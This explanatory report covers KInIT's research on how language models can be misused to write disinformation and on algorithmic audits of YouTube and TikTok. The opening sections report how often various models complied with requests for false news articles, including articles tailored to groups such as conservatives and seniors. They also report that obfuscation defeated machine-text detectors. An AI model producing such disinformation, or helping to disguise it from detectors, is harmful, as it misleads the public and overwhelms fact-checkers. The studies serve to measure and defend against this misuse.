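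The researchers also note that the study covers only English news articles and models available in the second half of 2023, and that it did not measure whether readers found the articles convincing. They put less effort into their requests than a determined propagandist would, and they did not disguise the texts to fool the detectors. Macko, Moro and colleagues (2024) later tested such disguises in *Authorship Obfuscation in Multilingual Machine-Generated Text Detection*, trying ten ways of altering texts against 37 detectors in 11 languages. Every method could defeat detection in every language, though some damaged the text so badly that a human reader would notice.

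### Disinformation for a chosen audience

In a second KInIT study, *Evaluation of LLM Vulnerabilities to Being Misused for Personalized Disinformation Generation* (2024), Zugecova, Macko and colleagues tested whether models could adapt false stories to particular readers. They used six models, six of the earlier narratives and seven broad audiences: European conservatives, European liberals, rural residents, urban residents, students, parents and seniors. They avoided religious groups and minorities for ethical reasons. Srba was the third of seven authors, and the paper appeared at ACL in 2025.

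For comparison, some of the 2,268 texts were written for no particular audience. Three language models rated how well each article suited its readers. To check those ratings, five people scored 109 articles, and the average human and machine scores correlated strongly, at 0.76. Both groups were better at recognising whether a text was personalised than at agreeing on how well it was personalised.

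When they did not refuse, all the models except Falcon, already an old model, mostly produced well-adapted articles. They adapted articles best for European conservatives and worst for students and urban residents. Refusal rates varied even more than in the first study. Google's Gemma 2 refused about two-thirds of the requests, Llama 3.1 about 5 percent, and GPT-4o, Mistral-Nemo and Vicuna 1 percent or less.

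Refusals were also somewhat rarer for personalised articles than for general ones. The authors consider this the most worrying result, but they acknowledge that other differences between the requests, such as length, may explain it. Personalisation made little difference to detection. On average, three detectors caught 91 percent of the general articles and 88 percent of the most closely adapted ones, and the best detector caught nearly all of both kinds. As in the first study, nobody tested whether the articles would persuade their intended readers.

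Both sets of results come from models that companies have since replaced, so the refusal rates are weak evidence about current ones. None of Srba's 2026 papers in the ACL Anthology repeats the tests on newer models, but two deal with related problems. In *MultiCW*, Hyben, Kula and colleagues (2026) found that smaller models trained to spot claims worth checking consistently outperformed 15 LLMs without such training. In *Authorship Attribution in Multilingual Machine-Generated Texts*, La Cava, Macko and colleagues (2026) tested methods for identifying which of seven models, if any, had written a text, and found that the methods often transferred poorly between language families.

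### Srba's forecast and the problem of reach

In the same 2023 interview, Srba said that nobody had yet seen language models used to create and spread disinformation, at least in Slovakia, but that this was "just a matter of time". Although he saw the technology as a threat, he was also teaching journalists to use it in their work. KInIT's two studies make his forecast plausible by showing that models could already write disinformation articles, but they cannot confirm it, because the researchers generated the texts themselves and did not look for machine-written articles in circulation.

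Being able to write disinformation also doesn't guarantee that it will influence people. Zugecova and colleagues acknowledge other researchers' objection that a campaign needs popular accounts or some other way to reach an audience, which a language model does not supply. They also cite research suggesting that messages aimed at narrow groups have only limited persuasive effects. If so, language models make disinformation cheaper to write, but the cost of writing it was never the main obstacle to influencing people.

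Vykopal and colleagues estimated that generating all 1,200 of their articles with ChatGPT would cost about ten dollars. The models also invented names, events and statistics to support the narratives, and the researchers worry that fact-checkers could not keep up with so many false details. That concern holds even if few readers believe any single article. The researchers expect the danger to be greater on social media, where a model could also help spread disinformation by replying to people individually, but they did not test this.

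The objection is a good reason not to treat either study as a measure of political influence, but it is less reassuring for fact-checkers. Their search tool can match many rewordings of an old claim to one existing fact-check. It can't do this for a newly invented detail, because no fact-check of it exists yet.

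## Audits of YouTube and TikTok

Recommender systems partly determine how far a false story spreads, but outsiders usually cannot inspect their code. Srba and his colleagues at KInIT study these systems mostly through sockpuppet audits, in which automated accounts imitate users on a live platform and the researchers record how the platform responds. *Model-based Algorithmic Auditing of Social Media AI Algorithms* (Srba, Pecher and colleagues, 2025) describes the method.

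Some platforms let researchers download data through a programming interface. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) explain in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* that such data can show what is on a platform, but not how the algorithm chooses from it. Real users can donate their viewing histories, which are more natural, but then researchers cannot set up the situations they want to test. In a sockpuppet audit, researchers use automated accounts, so they can run two that differ only in age, for instance, and compare the feeds. However, these accounts do not behave much like people.

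The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which sets duties for online platforms, requires another kind of audit. Every year, the largest platforms must choose and pay an outside firm to check whether they comply. The firm works mainly from documents, interviews and inspections of the system rather than simulated users.

### Filter bubbles on YouTube

*An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube* (Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues, 2021) won the RecSys award in 2021. Srba was one of its ten authors. Filter bubbles form when a system keeps recommending more of what a user has already watched. Earlier researchers had examined how people get into a bubble of misinformation, and this study also tested how they could get out.

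Their automated accounts first watched videos that promoted misinformation on a given topic, then videos that debunked it. Throughout, the researchers recorded the search results and recommendations that YouTube showed each account and checked them for misinformation to see whether a bubble formed in the first phase and whether it burst in the second.

Watching debunking videos did burst the bubbles, although the effect varied by topic, and in some situations no real bubble had formed. The team compared its results with those of an earlier audit and found little improvement, despite YouTube's promises to act against misinformation.

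It is encouraging that YouTube's recommendations responded to a change in viewing habits, but the researchers had programmed the accounts to make that change. A real user who believes a conspiracy theory may never choose to watch a series of videos debunking it.

### AI-Auditology

Audits like this take a lot of manual work, because people have to design the accounts' behaviour and label the videos. AI-Auditology, Srba's project to reduce that work, began as a 2022 proposal to the European Research Council that reached the second round of evaluation. Slovakia's EU-financed recovery plan then funded it from August 2024 to June 2026.

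KInIT's *D5.3 Dissemination, communication, exploitation and clustering report* (2026) lists 15 accepted papers from the project, six of them about auditing. Most of the others deal with learning from few labels, which the team needed to sort large numbers of videos automatically.

### Why TikTok audits are hard to repeat

In January and February 2025, Mosnar and colleagues reran experiments from two earlier studies of what influences TikTok's main feed, For You, one by Boeker and Urman and the other by Vombatkere and colleagues. They ran pairs of accounts that differed in one respect, such as their country, how long they watched certain videos, or whether they liked videos or followed creators. Each account scrolled through 250 videos in each of four sessions.

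Repeating the work took about nine person-months. The code from one earlier study lacked essential parts, and the link to the other's code did not work. TikTok had changed the structure of its web pages and did so several more times during the new study. Ads now made up about a quarter of the feed. TikTok banned five of the accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards. In Italy, it banned accounts so quickly that the team could not run the test.

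In the earlier studies, following a creator had influenced the feed most, but in 2025 the strongest signal was how long an account watched a video. TikTok could therefore lead users to niche content without their pressing a button. The algorithm had not necessarily changed, though, because TikTok may have been ignoring the accounts' likes and follows. When the team requested the data under EU privacy law, these actions were missing for most of the accounts. The same happened with ordinary accounts used only in a web browser.

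The results also depended on how similarity was measured. By a strict comparison of hashtags, feeds in different countries were roughly a tenth as similar as feeds within the United States. By a looser comparison, similarity was 80 to 90 percent within the United States and about 65 percent for most of the other countries.

This is a serious problem for using audits to enforce the law. A regulator that orders a platform to change its algorithm needs to repeat the audit later to check that the platform complied. If the videos, the web page and the auditors' code have all changed by then, a different result is little evidence that the algorithm changed.

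### Model-based auditing

Srba and colleagues responded with a proposal to describe audits in a general form and automate more of the work. KInIT's *Monitorovacia správa*, AI-Auditology's final report to its funder, describes the system they built. It works in four steps:

1. The researchers build a statistical model of a platform's users, covering their ages, genders, regions, interests and viewing times. Software draws the age, gender and region of each simulated user from these figures, then adds habits typical of such a person.
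2. They write an abstract scenario, which sets out the question, the kinds of users, the phases of the audit and what to measure, but contains nothing specific to one platform. Software then translates it into actions on TikTok or YouTube Shorts. People still have to help create the accounts, because platforms ask for phone checks and CAPTCHAs.
3. During the audit, a language model predicts how the simulated user would react to each video. If the video matches the user's interests, the account watches it to the end, likes it and bookmarks it. Otherwise the account skips it.
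4. Language models label the videos, for example by topic and stance, so that the researchers can calculate how the feed changed.

To choose a model for labelling topics and stances, the team compared several on 350 TikTok videos that people had labelled. GPT-4.1 did best. Using each video's description and audio transcript, it identified the topic correctly in 95 to 98 percent of cases and the stance in 90 to 100 percent, depending on the subject.

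The model's accuracy is probably lower on a real feed than on the test videos, because Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) found those videos with simple searches such as "proof earth is flat", which tend to return clear cases. In their study, *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, the same model decided what each account watched and labelled what appeared in its feed. If it misclassified a certain type of video, the mistake would affect both the account's behaviour and the measurement.

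The model of users is also a weak point. TikTok did not provide the data the team wanted, so the researchers relied on surveys, published research and marketing statistics. These sources describe groups of users but contain little about what one person does from minute to minute. KInIT states that two later TikTok studies confirmed that the method produces more representative groups of users. However, all the accounts in one study were aged 18 to 24, and the other study analysed only three pairs. Those designs suited the studies' questions, but the accounts were not a representative sample of TikTok's users.

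Both studies also used TikTok in a web browser, where likes may not affect recommendations. A reusable scenario makes an audit easier to repeat, but the platform's content still changes. If the feed looks different a year later, the cause may be a change in the algorithm or in the videos people post.

### Polarising topics

Pecher and colleagues tested whether TikTok gradually steers users towards divisive content. They chose four polarising topics (flat-earth theories, vaccination, climate change and US politics), with cooking as a neutral comparison. In September 2025 and January 2026 they ran 68 accounts through servers in the United States. Each account spent a day searching for suitable videos and then 9 or 15 days reacting to its For You feed. In total, the accounts came across more than 80,000 different videos.

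Of the 68 accounts, 64 took one side of a polarising topic and also responded to cooking videos. Half of these searched for both subjects on the first day. The other half searched only for the polarising one, to imitate users who start with a more extreme profile. The remaining four accounts watched videos from both sides of US politics.

The researchers tracked the share of videos that matched an account's interests, the balance between its polarising topic and cooking, and the balance between the two sides of the polarising topic.

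TikTok adapted strongly to the accounts' interests, but much more to cooking than to most of the polarising topics. For vaccination and climate change, the feed shifted markedly towards neutral videos. TikTok kept recommending videos about US politics, however, and a growing share of these videos opposed right-wing politics. Accounts generally saw more videos that agreed with their position.

Several earlier studies had found that TikTok pushed users towards right-leaning videos. Pecher and colleagues suggest that events in the United States may explain why they found the opposite. If people were posting more videos critical of the right, TikTok could have shown more of them without any change to its algorithm. The study is somewhat reassuring about vaccine and climate misinformation in late 2025, but it is weak evidence of a lasting political bias in either direction.

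### Commercial content shown to minors

The DSA bans platforms from showing minors ads based on profiling, which means using personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. But it counts something as an ad only if somebody pays the platform to promote it, so a video that a brand pays an influencer directly to make doesn't count. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, 2026) investigated the effect of this gap.

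They ran pairs of TikTok accounts in Germany. The accounts in each pair had the same gender and interest, but one had a stated age of 16 or 17 and the other 20 or 21. The researchers spent a day searching for videos on each account's topic, then ran the account for an hour a day over ten days in December 2025. They left out a fourth pair, interested in politics, because its feeds had filled with AI-generated satire and videos about Pakistani politics, which were hard for both the software and the researchers to label.

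The other three pairs, interested in beauty, fitness and gaming, saw 7,095 videos. A model that analyses images as well as text classified 1,346 of them as commercial. It sorted these into formal ads, for which TikTok is paid, and other promotional videos, with or without a label from the creator. Two researchers each checked 113 videos and agreed with the model on the type of ad in about 90 percent of cases.

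To measure profiling, the researchers took the share of an account's ads that matched its interest. They then subtracted the share of ads on the same topic among accounts of the same age with other interests. For example, the minor interested in beauty saw 148 commercial videos that were not formal ads, and 92 percent of them were about beauty. For the other two minors, the figure was 6 percent, so the profiling effect was 86 percentage points. The full results, in percentage points, were:

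| Interest | Formal ads: minor | Formal ads: adult | Other commercial videos: minor | Other commercial videos: adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | −24 | 16 | 86 | 60 |
| Fitness | no ads | 10 | 84 | 67 |
| Gaming | 33 | 14 | 93 | 87 |

For each interest, profiling was five to eight times as strong in the minor's other commercial videos as in the adult's formal ads, where the law permits profiling. The minors saw 237 of these other videos, and creators had labelled only 14 of them. The researchers found no consistent profiling in the minors' formal ads and concluded that TikTok was complying with the ban as written, but that conclusion rests on only 28 ads.

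The "five to eight times" figure compares two age groups and two kinds of content at once. Within the same kind of content, the effect for minors was only 1.1 to 1.4 times as strong as for adults, so the main difference is between formal ads and other promotion. The results also don't show that anyone deliberately targeted teenagers, because an account that likes every beauty video will get more beauty videos, and many of those promote products.

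The legal argument holds despite this objection. Solarova and colleagues point out that EU privacy law defines profiling by what a system does with personal data, and a feed that infers a teenager's interests from viewing habits fits that definition. They recommend defining advertising by its commercial purpose, requiring platforms to find and label undisclosed ads, and banning the profiling of minors for all commercial content. They also want the yearly DSA audits to include tests like theirs.

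The study won one of three best paper awards at FAccT 2026, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing that accepted 325 papers. According to KInIT, the team is in direct contact with TikTok representatives, who expressed interest in the results.

### What the official auditors checked

Srba also co-wrote *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026), a review of the audits that the DSA itself requires. It examines the first reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, published in late 2024. The accounting firm EY audited the first three platforms and KPMG audited TikTok. The review covers three duties: giving users control over recommendations, not showing minors ads based on profiling, and not targeting ads by sensitive data such as health or political opinions.

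The auditors checked the same duties in very different ways:

- To check users' control over recommendations, EY compared YouTube's output before and after a change of settings. For Facebook and Instagram, it checked only that the settings were available and easy to reach. KPMG wrote that it lacked the evidence to judge whether TikTok's settings had worked throughout the period.
- For the protection of minors, EY stated that YouTube distinguished them from adults with reasonable accuracy, but gave no method or figures. For Meta's platforms, it accepted the age that users had entered.
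- On sensitive data, EY noted that YouTube did not offer advertisers such categories and that Meta's contracts made advertisers responsible for the data they used. KPMG tested whether TikTok blocked ads containing forbidden keywords. None of these checks would reveal an algorithm that reached the same people by analysing their behaviour.

KPMG gave TikTok negative conclusions where it admitted that it could not test something properly. The other platforms' auditors faced similar difficulties but gave positive conclusions. If this pattern continues, auditors will have little reason to be open about the limits of their work, especially since the platforms pay them.

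The review covers only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential annexes may describe more thorough tests. It recommends audits with simulated users, a method its authors are developing, as an addition to the existing audits rather than a replacement, because simulated users cannot check a company's security practices or internal organisation. The review acknowledges that such audits are technically demanding, often unrealistic and hard to repeat.

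### Independent oversight and access to data

*Beyond the Checkbox*, which Srba co-wrote, argues that outside researchers should have a role in overseeing platforms. They could conduct official audits, verify the results of other audits, or assess whether a platform is making a real effort to comply. In October 2025 Srba and Sara Solarova presented their analysis of the DSA audits at the EU Disinfo conference. Later that month he joined a panel at Techsummit whose Slovak title translates as "Who guards the algorithms?"

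His team has had trouble getting data from TikTok. KInIT reports that it applied several times for access to TikTok's research interface and appealed the decisions. TikTok eventually offered a restricted online environment that did not provide the type or amount of data the project needed.

Sockpuppet audits do not need TikTok's cooperation, but they may breach its terms of service. Mosnar and colleagues argue that the DSA permits this for research on systemic risks (serious harms a large platform may cause to society). The accounts also add views and likes to real videos, so the team kept their number low and, after the 2025 study, undid whatever actions it could.

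The auditing work will continue in CEDMO 3.0, a new phase of the Central European disinformation observatory. According to KInIT, the EU's Digital Europe Programme had selected it for funding by the end of June 2026. The team plans to audit how social media algorithms behave during elections in Slovakia, the Czech Republic and Poland. These audits will be difficult because, according to Mosnar and colleagues, elections are among the subjects that make an audit hard to repeat. The team has also applied for grants to use the same method to study political polarisation, online radicalisation and climate disinformation.
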